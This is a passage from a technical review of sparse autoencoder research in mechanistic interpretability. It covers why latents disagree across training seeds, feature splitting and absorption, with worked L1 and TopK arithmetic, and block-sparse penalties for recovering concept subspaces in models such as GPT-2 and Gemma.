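Atoms that spread equally over $r$ directions and not at all over the rest have an effective rank of $r$. For equal numbers of atoms, the effective rank as a fraction of GPT-2's 768 dimensions was about 0.81 for stable latents, 0.65 for unstable latents, and 0.59 for latents with $\hat p_i$ of at most 0.01.

They then tested whether the region is the same in each run. The directions along which one run's unstable atoms spread most captured nearly as much of another run's unstable atoms as of the first run's own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run also worked almost equally well in another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every atom unstable would score below 0.2.

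The last piece of evidence is a toy model with an ambiguity deliberately built in. Its activations have 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight random features of equal strength. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces that the runs found for them were more similar than expected by chance.

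### Hundreds of dimensions are not a concept subspace

An effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 in a 768-dimensional space corresponds to 450 to 500 dimensions, while the weekday plane has only two. The effective rank would be about the same whether those several hundred dimensions contained two hundred separate planes, each with its own free rotation, or 1,600 unrelated directions that avoid part of the space.

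Transfer between runs has the same weakness. Two sets of 1,600 vectors drawn at random from the same lopsided distribution will spread most along the same directions, even if the sets have no vector in common and no small group of vectors shares a plane. The test also becomes easy when it keeps many directions, since a random 450-dimensional subspace captures 59% of the squared length of an average atom. The transfer does show that unstable atoms occupy a consistent part of activation space, so they are not pure noise.

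The matching rule creates a more serious problem for small subspaces. An atom counts as reappearing if another run has an atom within 45.6 degrees. In a plane with four atoms 90 degrees apart, every direction is within 45 degrees of some atom. One run's atoms could therefore be rotated by any angle relative to the other's, and all four would still count as matches.

In larger subspaces, a rotation can leave an atom with no match in the other run. Suppose each run represents a $b$-dimensional subspace with perpendicular axes and an atom at both ends of every axis, and the two sets of axes differ by a random rotation. An atom then has a match if one of its $b$ coordinates in the other run's axes has an absolute value of at least 0.7. The probability of a match follows from the geometry of the sphere.

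| Dimensions of the subspace | Chance that an atom reappears |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 8 | 29% |
| 12 | 9% |
| 16 | 3% |

On average, free rotation puts an atom below the 5% limit for unstable latents only in subspaces of about 15 dimensions or more. Atoms match more often if the tiling is finer, and less often if a run uses fewer atoms for the subspace. The weekday plane, the clearest case of ambiguous axes, would therefore normally count as stable even if its axes varied freely between runs. Most unstable latents must come from larger subspaces or from some other cause.

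The 0.25 reported for the toy result is almost exactly the probability, 0.253, that two random directions in a plane are within 45.6 degrees of each other. This suggests that the figure comes from comparing one atom from each run, not from searching the whole dictionary for the nearest match. If an SAE put 20 evenly spaced atoms in the plane, the nearest match would never be more than 9 degrees away, so every atom there would reappear.

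The planted atoms are identifiable in principle. About 34% of the toy's activations contain exactly one feature from the plane and seven others, so an SAE with eight active latents has one latent left for the plane. The planted dictionary reconstructs such an activation exactly, whereas 20 evenly spaced atoms at other angles leave a small error. If all features have length one, the average error is about 0.03% of the squared length of a typical activation. This difference is so small that it barely affects training, and each seed ends at a different dictionary with nearly the same error.

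Gerasimov and colleagues used the same kind of activation to find some of the planted atoms. They took the inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted atoms than the SAE's own atoms were. The method requires knowing how many atoms were planted. Reconstruction did not improve when they put the centres into the SAE and retrained the encoder.

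They say that their results support one concrete mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model. I would add that the toy setup does not show that it produces most of them either.

### Bad minima and collapsed activations

SAEs trained from different seeds can also disagree when the true features are single directions that the data fully determine. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features that never appear together and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The ideal SAE gives each feature its own latent and has no error. But suppose latent 1 fires for both features and points halfway between them, while latent 2 never fires and so receives no training signal. The total squared error is then 1, and changing only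 the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce it while the firing pattern stays the same.

If latent 1 points at an angle $t$ from the first feature, the errors on the two features are $\sin^2 t$ and $\cos^2 t$. These add up to 1 at every angle, including halfway between the features, so two seeds could leave the latent at quite different angles even though both features are one-dimensional and the data contain no ambiguity about them.

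Tang and colleagues prove that spurious minima, points where training can stop short of the best solution, exist for many ways of lumping features together. Their theory assumes that features nearly always appear alone, and these points may be saddles, which noisy training can escape. But they also found that restarting dead latents during training lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, so ordinary training had not reached the best solution. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) adds that for some data the number of local minima is exponentially large. None of these results measures how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from these minima.

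The shape of the activations may also contribute to the disagreement. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. Many latents die when an SAE's atoms are initialised in random directions that the activations hardly use. Initialising the atoms inside the active subspace and changing the optimiser cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

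The 60% describes activations from attention layers, while the effective rank of the unstable atoms describes SAEs trained on the residual stream. The two numbers are close, and Gerasimov and colleagues mention a possible link, but they are not directly comparable. Dead latents are also a poor explanation of the unstable group. If they stayed near their random starting directions, they would spread over the whole space and raise the group's effective rank rather than lower it. A better hypothesis is that the unstable atoms represent what attention layers write into the residual stream. One could check this by measuring how much of each unstable atom lies in the subspace that the attention outputs occupy. Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes latents to die, and they did not study agreement between seeds.

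### Rare features and a small dictionary

If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, the SAE must leave some out, and the seed may influence which. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers a feature if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where the features run from most to least common, $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and $C$ is a constant. A feature is safe, in other words, if it is common compared with everything that does not fit. If frequency falls as the square of the rank, a dictionary of 10,000 atoms is guaranteed only about the 100 commonest features, up to a constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the guarantee.

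This would explain why common latents agree and rare ones don't, and why agreement falls with width, since wider dictionaries learn more of the rare features. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found in SAEs for text-embedding models that more common latents were more likely to have a match in every larger SAE. Their theorem rules out ambiguous subspaces by assuming that any small set of atoms is far from linearly dependent, which is false for three atoms in one plane. Disagreement can therefore arise without multidimensional features.

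Song and colleagues found that autoencoders trained from different seeds disagreed even on synthetic data that had only one-dimensional features, in random directions. When the SAE had 80 latents for 800 features, latents from different runs had a mean similarity of 0.60. When it had 160 latents for 80 features, almost every true feature had a close match, with a mean similarity of 0.95, but the mean similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents learned different directions in each run. On Pythia-160M, the similarity of matched latents rose steadily with how often they fired, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

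Rarity explains only part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents reappeared in all eight other runs and the least frequent in none, but among those in between, many orphans fired more often than latents that every run shared.

### Encoders that miss the best code

Finding the best sparse code for an activation requires a search, but an SAE computes its code with one matrix multiplication and one thresholding step. The resulting loss in code quality is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code from a lower-dimensional activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that, in practice, an SAE's code can be worse than the best code available for its own dictionary.

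*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that this gap, along with imperfect optimisation, might explain the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, since the features should be unique under the theory of ideal sparse coding. This is plausible because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes, so encoders that make different mistakes will pull the atoms in different directions, but it remains untested. The theory also assumes that each activation has only one sparse code, which was not true of the four atoms in a plane in the previous section.

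### An experiment that would separate the causes

The causes differ in what the second run does with the missing feature, so the most useful test would compare the runs on individual tokens. It would collect the tokens on which an unstable latent in run A fires and measure run B's reconstruction error along that latent's atom. If B represents the same content with other atoms, its error in that direction will be small. If B lacks the capacity to represent the feature, the error will be about as large as A's activation.

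The next step is to test whether a small group (say, fewer than ten) of the latents B uses on those tokens spans the same subspace as a small group in A. The comparison needs a control group of equally rare latents that fire on other tokens, since latents could match merely because they lie in the shared 450-dimensional region. Comparing angles between whole subspaces rather than between atoms avoids the problem with the 0.7 threshold.

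| Cause | Run B's error along the missing atom | Small groups span the same subspace | What should bring the runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rotation in a small subspace | Small | Yes | An extra rule for choosing axes |
| Spurious minima | Large in the run with the worse minimum | No | Restarting dead or badly placed latents |
| Too few latents for rare features | Large | No | More latents, for any given feature |
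| Encoder limits | Uneven across tokens | Sometimes | A search for the best code |

Swapping atoms between runs A and B would distinguish ties from spurious minima more directly. The test would replace a group of B's atoms with the matching group from A, search for the best codes, and compare the loss before and after. If the groups tie, the loss stays the same. If one run is in a spurious minimum, swapping lowers the loss in one direction and raises it in the other. Searching for the codes also removes the encoder from the comparison.

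Changing the width alone would not be enough. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose slightly, from 3.1% to 4.0%, at layer 10 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%. A wider dictionary can settle one feature while adding several rarer ones, so under the rare-feature account the unstable share could rise or fall. None of the accounts obviously explains the large increase in Pythia. The token-level test would follow the same features throughout, and the 96 dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2 already provide most of what that test needs.

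## Feature splitting and feature absorption

A wider dictionary adds rare features, but it can also split latents that a narrower dictionary had. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ASCII characters.

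Using more atoms to represent the same ring as the dictionary grows would also look like feature splitting, so some splits may come from multidimensional features. Others may come from categories that contain narrower categories, where every feature is a single direction.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information that the smaller SAE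 already had.

Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. The other 879 represented roughly the same information as the smaller SAE's 768 latents, so most of the added latents captured new information and only about 110 went to finer descriptions of old information. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error averaged 3.29 on the tokens where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's averaged 2.52 and 2.23 on the same two sets of tokens.

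Some of the 879 resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, so they combined features instead of splitting one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so "blue square" needs one latent instead of two. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. This can happen even when colour and shape are completely independent and each value needs only one direction.

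*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for atoms that combine several features by training a second SAE on the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 atoms. The atom for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of an atom's parts, it picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. The decomposition also doesn't establish that GPT-2 builds Einstein from these parts, because an L1 penalty favours atoms that merge features which occur together, and a second SAE would then separate them again.

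### Parents that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues set out to show that larger SAEs keep most of the features that smaller ones find. They trained nine TopK SAEs, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on each of two models that embed a whole text as one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-based Nemotron. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. If splitting simply replaced broad features with narrower ones, far fewer atoms should have had such matches.

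They also followed broad "parent" features and the narrower "child" features that imply them. In one family, the parent was words starting with "a" and the children were words starting with "ab", "ap" and so on. For each prefix, the table gives the share of examples on which the best "a" latent in the Gemini SAEs fired.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
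| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents fired on "ab", "ap" and "as", and the broad latent had mostly stopped firing on them. At the largest size, the broad latent had returned and fired alongside the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available to the family. With one latent, an SAE learns a direction for the whole family. With a few more, it gives each child an atom that also contains some of the parent's direction. With enough latents, it can represent the parent and each child separately. In the 2,048-latent SAE, the "ab" atom was a mixture of about 0.85 of the pure "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction, taking the largest SAE's atoms as pure.

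However, the number of active latents also rose with width, from 32 in the four smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size, so they were probably in the range where parents disappear. This would explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers, although Peng and colleagues studied only embeddings of whole texts and say the next step is to test activations inside a language model.

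Their result is compatible with manifolds, because comparing atoms by direction cannot detect a finer tiling. Suppose a small SAE covers a ring with eight atoms and a larger one covers it with 16 evenly spaced atoms. Each of the small SAE's atoms then lies within 11.25 degrees of one in the larger SAE, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so all eight count as persistent even though each has split in two.

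Comparing when latents fire is a stricter test than comparing their directions. If a fine tile fires on a quarter of the inputs that activate a coarse tile, and both fire rarely and at a steady strength, their activations correlate at about 0.5. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of Gemini's features and 66.4% of Nemotron's persisted, which is 13 and 3 percentage points lower than for directions. Tiles that keep dividing should appear in that gap, so they probably make up a small part of these dictionaries. This bound is rough because the two comparisons may match different features. Peng and colleagues regard manifolds as compatible with their theory, because single-direction features with correlated activations can trace out a curve. In their SAEs, small groups of latents did this for dates and colours.

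### A latent with a hole in it

In the middle row of the table, the broad latent still exists but doesn't fire on most words that begin with "ab". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Ordinary splitting is less of a problem. In one SAE, for example, they found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with uppercase "L", which together cover the letter. Absorption, by contrast, leaves a latent that looks like a detector for a general concept but misses some cases for no obvious reason.

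"A is for Absorption" (Chanin et al., 2024) uses first letters as its test case because the correct answer is always known. Chanin et al. gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, recorded the activation at that word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then compared the probes with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that no latent matched the probes' accuracy.

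In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 detected words starting with "s" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which detects the word "short", fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for "s", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter. This had little effect when the "s" direction was first removed from the latent's contribution, so the "short" latent was supplying the information that the word starts with "s".

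To measure absorption more widely, they selected the main latents for each letter, adding a latent only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This counts ordinary splits, such as the two cases of "l", as part of the letter's representation. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly and on which every main latent was silent. A word counted as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. The absorption rate is

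$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with fewer active latents. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on two other models. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it will answer. It also misses cases in which absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher.

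The closest figures come from Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiment, which uses a later version of the test. In this version, an absorbing latent must supply at least 40% of the letter's direction. In TopK SAEs with 24,576 latents, the absorption rate was 22.0% with 60 active latents, 22.8% with 120 and 17.8% with 240. About one word in five was therefore missing from the latents for its first letter.

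### The arithmetic of a parent and a child

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption in a toy model without any multidimensional features. The model had four features, each a single direction perpendicular to the others, and they trained an SAE on it with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1, which fires on 5% of inputs, fired only when feature 0 did, which fires on 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of both directions.

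The L1 penalty explains feature absorption. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, both with strength 1. The parent appears alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. The intended dictionary has the atoms $p$ and $c$, while the absorbed dictionary has $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$.

| Dictionary | L1 cost, parent alone | L1 cost, parent and child | Average L1 cost | Average active latents |
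|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.414 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but absorption lowers the L1 penalty by 10% and the number of active latents by 17%. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the shrinkage that L1 training causes, absorption still lowers the total loss by 9%.

The absorbed dictionary works only because the child never appears alone. To reconstruct $c$ by itself, the dictionary would have to subtract $p$, which it cannot do because activations cannot be negative. Its closest approximation activates the mixed atom at 0.71 and leaves half of the child's squared length unexplained. When the features fire independently, the child does appear alone, and this reconstruction error favors the intended atoms.

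Absorption can be partial when the strengths of the parent and child vary. Suppose the parent is always at least half as strong as the child. The child's atom can then include half a unit of $p$ for every unit of $c$, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. When both have strength 1, the parent's latent fires at 0.5 instead of 1, and the L1 norm of the activations falls from 2 to 1.62. The absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues misses this weak firing. If the child can be arbitrarily strong compared with the parent, moving any fixed share of $p$ into the child's atom would require the parent's latent to have a negative activation on some input. Peng and colleagues assume the child can be this strong in their theorem on hierarchies, which is part of the reason the theorem can guarantee a latent that fires on every case of the parent.

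### Why a strict hierarchy cannot be optimal

Dorrell derives a general condition that any locally optimal L1 dictionary must meet, whatever process produced the data. Let $a_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ and $\bar a_j$ its average over the data. For latents that are sometimes off, define the rescaled activation $r_j=a_j/\bar a_j-1$, which equals −1 when the latent is off and 0 when it is at its average. The condition for latent $d$ is

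$$-\big(\cos\theta_{d1},\,\dots,\,\cos\theta_{dm}\big)\;\in\;\mathrm{Conv}\big\{(r_1,\dots,r_m)\;:\;a_d=0\big\},$$

where $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between atoms $d$ and $j$, and Conv denotes all weighted averages of a set of points. In words, the condition compares the angles between atom $d$ and the others with what the other latents do while latent $d$ is off. If the others vary widely during that time, almost any angles are allowed.

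Now let $d$ be a parent, such as "dog", with a child "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the child's rescaled activation is always −1 in those cases. Any weighted average of these values is also −1, so the condition requires $\cos\theta=1$, which means the two atoms would have to be identical. A strict hierarchy is unstable at any other angle.

The direction in which the loss falls is easy to find. For a small $\varepsilon$,

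$$a_p\,p+a_c\,c=(a_p-\varepsilon a_c)\,p+a_c\,(c+\varepsilon p).$$

The reconstruction stays the same, but part of the parent's activation has moved into the child's atom. This lowers the parent's activation by $\varepsilon a_c$. The child's atom is now longer by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and rescaling it to unit length adds $\varepsilon a_c\cos\theta$ to the child's activation. Total activation therefore falls by $\varepsilon a_c(1-\cos\theta)$, which is positive unless the atoms coincide. The step is possible because the parent is active whenever the child is, so $a_p-\varepsilon a_c$ stays above zero if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

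Absorption removes the instability. In the example from the table, the absorbed dictionary's two latents never fire together. While the parent's latent is off, the child's rescaled activation ranges from −1 to 19, which includes the required value of −0.71. Complete splitting into one latent per breed also makes the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

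To check the condition on a real model, he tested an L1 SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs formed by its 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. This fits the theory, but the test is lenient. If two atoms are nearly perpendicular, the condition holds as long as the child fires at its average strength or above on at least one token where the parent is off, and a large text sample will usually contain such a token. Violations did appear when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia, or on computer code. In French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired, which made it a strict parent.

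In these derivations, every feature is a single direction and the data fully determine the intended dictionary, yet the SAE can lower its loss by learning a different one. Absorption under an L1 penalty therefore occurs because a distorted dictionary has lower loss than the intended one, not because the two are tied. It would occur even if no concept in the network were multidimensional.

### When the number of active latents is fixed

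For TopK SAEs, the result depends on how many latents an input leaves free for the parent and the child. If two are free, both dictionaries in the table reconstruct the input exactly and have the same loss. If only one is free, the intended dictionary has to drop a feature, so absorption again gives a lower loss. The second case is probably common, because real activations contain many features that compete for a limited number of active latents.

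*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of competition in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. In the TopK SAEs, the encoder usually gave the parent's latent a positive score on the words it missed, but other latents scored higher and were selected instead. As the number of active latents allowed increased, the chance that the parent's latent fired along with the child's rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. At the highest setting, the latents were too broad, and each covered several concepts.

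They also found absorption that a pure hierarchy doesn't predict. In one SAE, the main latent for "s" missed 682 words, and a latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them, although it also fired on strings such as "estanding". Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent did not start with the relevant letter. An absorbing latent that fires on such tokens is only a partial child of the letter's main latent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between learned concepts instead of a hierarchy. They add that 99.99% of absorbing latents fire on some tokens where the parent does not, but this figure is less informative than it looks, because absorption itself guarantees this.

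A tight budget can produce absorption without a strict hierarchy. Suppose only one latent is available for each input, and the child appears with the parent half the time and alone the other half. The best atom for the child is then tilted 32 degrees from $c$ towards $p$. Using this atom instead of $c$ reduces the average squared error on inputs with the child from 0.5 to 0.19. The tilted atom is slightly wrong for the child alone but nearly right when both features are present, and the parent's latent stays inactive in both cases.

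If this explanation were complete, allowing more active latents should steadily reduce absorption. The first-letter results for Gemma and the return of the "a" latent in the embedding models fit this prediction, but the GPT-2 results of Dalili and Mahdavi do not fit it well. With BatchTopK, the absorption rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1% when they raised the average number of active latents from 60 to 240. Perhaps the main latents become so broad that the test no longer picks out the right ones, but nobody has checked this.

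### Does giving each concept a subspace remove absorption?

Another result, however, seems to connect absorption with geometry. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a GPT-2 model, SASA, with groups of six directions. It activates the groups with the longest activations and does not penalize the coordinates inside a group. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs that had the same number of atoms, active coordinates and training tokens.

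The evaluation includes two absorption tests. One uses first letters and treats every coordinate as a separate latent, even in SASA. The other uses ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours, and scores each SASA group as one unit. In both tests, "full" absorption requires every main latent or group to be off, while "mean" absorption also counts cases in which some are on but contribute too little. The last row gives the share of GPT-2's predictive ability that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

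| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First letters, full absorption | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Concept families, mean absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Concept families, full absorption | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
| Predictive ability kept | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

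SASA reduces absorption by roughly half or more, but it loses three to four times as much of GPT-2's predictive ability. Its groups were also slightly harder to describe. A language model's explanations predicted with 83.2% accuracy when a SASA group would fire, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the ordinary latents.

SASA's advantage on first letters depends on dictionary size and sparsity. Dalili and Mahdavi tested three levels of each, and SASA had the lowest mean absorption in only four of the nine combinations. TopK was best in three and BatchTopK in two. SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine, but that measure is biased towards it. An ordinary latent is off on most tokens, whereas all six coordinates of a SASA group are usually non-zero whenever the group fires. A main coordinate can therefore count as active because its group is representing something else.

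On concept families, SASA had the lowest absorption in all nine combinations, although one was practically a draw, at 58.1% against 58.6%. SASA's lower reconstruction quality explains some of this lead. With 12,288 atoms, SASA needs 240 active coordinates to keep 99.3% of the predictive ability, while TopK keeps 99.2% with 60. At those settings, mean family absorption is 36.6% for SASA and 43.4% for TopK, and each figure varies by 8 to 10 points between training runs. On first letters, TopK has the lower mean absorption at the same settings, 11.0% against 14.8% for SASA.

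Even a clear reduction in absorption would not show that multidimensional geometry causes it. A group of six directions can hold a parent feature and several of its children, each an ordinary single-direction feature. Activating the parent and a child together then uses one group, the same as activating either one alone, so the SAE no longer gains sparsity by turning the parent off. Groups should therefore reduce absorption whether the features inside them form a ring or a hierarchy.

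Group size seems to affect the two tests differently. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, while first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. With the smaller dictionary and 30 active coordinates, narrower groups even lowered first-letter absorption, from 14.9% to 7.7%. Families such as colours and weekdays seem to benefit from having several directions in one unit, while first letters don't consistently benefit. We would expect this if families fill subspaces and first letters are single directions, but it could also be because families have more children to accommodate.

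A cleaner experiment would use two synthetic datasets with known features, one with only single-direction parents and children and the other with rings of the same size and frequency. If groups reduced absorption equally in both, the reduction would not be evidence about geometry. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on synthetic subspaces of known dimension, but not on a hierarchy of single directions.

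### Telling a hierarchy from a tiling

The simplest test is to count how many dimensions the atoms span. A group of related latents whose atoms span about as many dimensions as it has members is probably a family of categories, whereas a group that spans far fewer is covering a shared region. For example, suppose a parent splits into seven children, and each child's atom is an equal mix of the parent direction and a direction of its own, with all these directions perpendicular. Any two of the atoms then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and together they span seven dimensions. Seven atoms evenly spaced around a ring span only two dimensions, and their similarities fall from 0.62 between neighbours to −0.90 between the atoms farthest apart.

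Widening the dictionary, with enough active latents, gives a second test for telling a split hierarchy from a tiled ring. In a hierarchy, the parent eventually regains its own latent and the children's atoms lose the component they shared, so they become less similar. In the Gemini SAEs of Peng and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between atoms for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The atoms that tile a ring move closer together as their number grows.

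By these tests, the "a" prefixes form a hierarchy. First letters and the words that absorb them almost certainly do too, since words are discrete and nothing lies halfway between "short" and "snake". The base64 split is probably also a hierarchy, because letters, digits and encoded ASCII are categories, but this judgment is based on descriptions of the atoms, not measurements of them.

Temperatures look like a tiled region, since the Llama latents that Bhalla and colleagues studied overlap smoothly and splitting has no natural list of temperatures at which to end. Years are a mixed case, because the separate latents for decades and final digits are more like the combinations of colour and shape. Months also seem to involve some tiling, because a hierarchy with one child per month would account for only about a dozen of the 77 month latents in the Mistral SAE.

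Weekdays fall between the two types. Seven atoms pointing at the days would span far fewer than seven dimensions, so they would look like a tiling. But if the ring is really seven discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, splitting "weekday" into seven latents follows real divisions in the data, and the splitting should largely stop at seven, apart from further splits caused by scatter around each day. For such a concept, the span of the atoms is misleading on its own, so one also has to check whether activations occur between the atoms and whether moving through the gap changes the model's output gradually or in a jump.

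## Recovering whole subspaces with block sparsity

SASA, the GPT-2 model from the absorption tests, treats six directions as one unit, or block. This is an example of block sparsity, which penalizes the number of active blocks but not the coordinates inside them. One block can then hold the whole weekday plane, and adding atoms inside the plane no longer lowers the penalty.

### A penalty that ignores rotations

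Suppose a dictionary has $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. The rows of the matrix $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, and the row $z_g$ holds its $b$ coordinates, which are all zero when the block is off. For an activation $h$, the best code minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert h-\sum_g z_g D_g\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\#\{g : z_g\neq 0\}.$$

The last term is $\lambda$ times the number of active blocks. With $b=1$, the number of active blocks is the number of active latents, as in an ordinary SAE. With larger blocks, the term is $2\lambda$ for an input that contains a weekday and a tense, wherever the input lies in the two planes.

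Now turn the axes of one block by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that its directions become $QD_g$ and its coordinates become $z_gQ^\top$.

1. The block's contribution $z_gD_g$ stays the same, by the identity from the section on axes, so the reconstruction error does too.
2. The length of the coordinates stays the same, because $\lVert z_gQ^\top\rVert_2^2=z_gQ^\top Qz_g^\top=\lVert z_g\rVert_2^2$. A block that was on stays on, and the count doesn't change.
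3. If an encoder computes $z_g=hW_g$, replacing $W_g$ with $W_gQ^\top$ produces the turned coordinates. A rule that selects the longest blocks then selects the same ones as before.

Rotating the basis within each block independently leaves the loss exactly unchanged, so each block has $b(b-1)/2$ free angles. This holds for any data, whereas the near-tie between bases for the seven weekdays under an L1 penalty depended on how the days were spaced.

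A block penalty that is unchanged by rotations and reflections can depend only on a code's length, because some rotation or reflection carries any code to any other of the same length. For example, the same point might have the code $(0.6, 0.8)$ in one set of axes and $(1, 0)$ in another. Both codes have length 1, so the block penalty scores them equally. Their L1 norms are 1.4 and 1, so an L1 penalty prefers the second set of axes. The block penalty therefore identifies a subspace but, by design, not the axes within it.

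Fel and colleagues derive the count from a simple prior. Each block is off with probability $1-\pi$, and an active block's coordinates fall evenly over a ball of radius $R$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises the objective above, with

$$\lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal B_R)\Big).$$

This supports the form of the penalty better than its strength, because the ball's volume depends on the unit of measurement. For $b=3$ and $\pi=0.01$, the logarithm is 6.0 if $R=1$, but 8.1 in units half as long, where the same ball has $R=2$.

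### Three block-sparse featurizers

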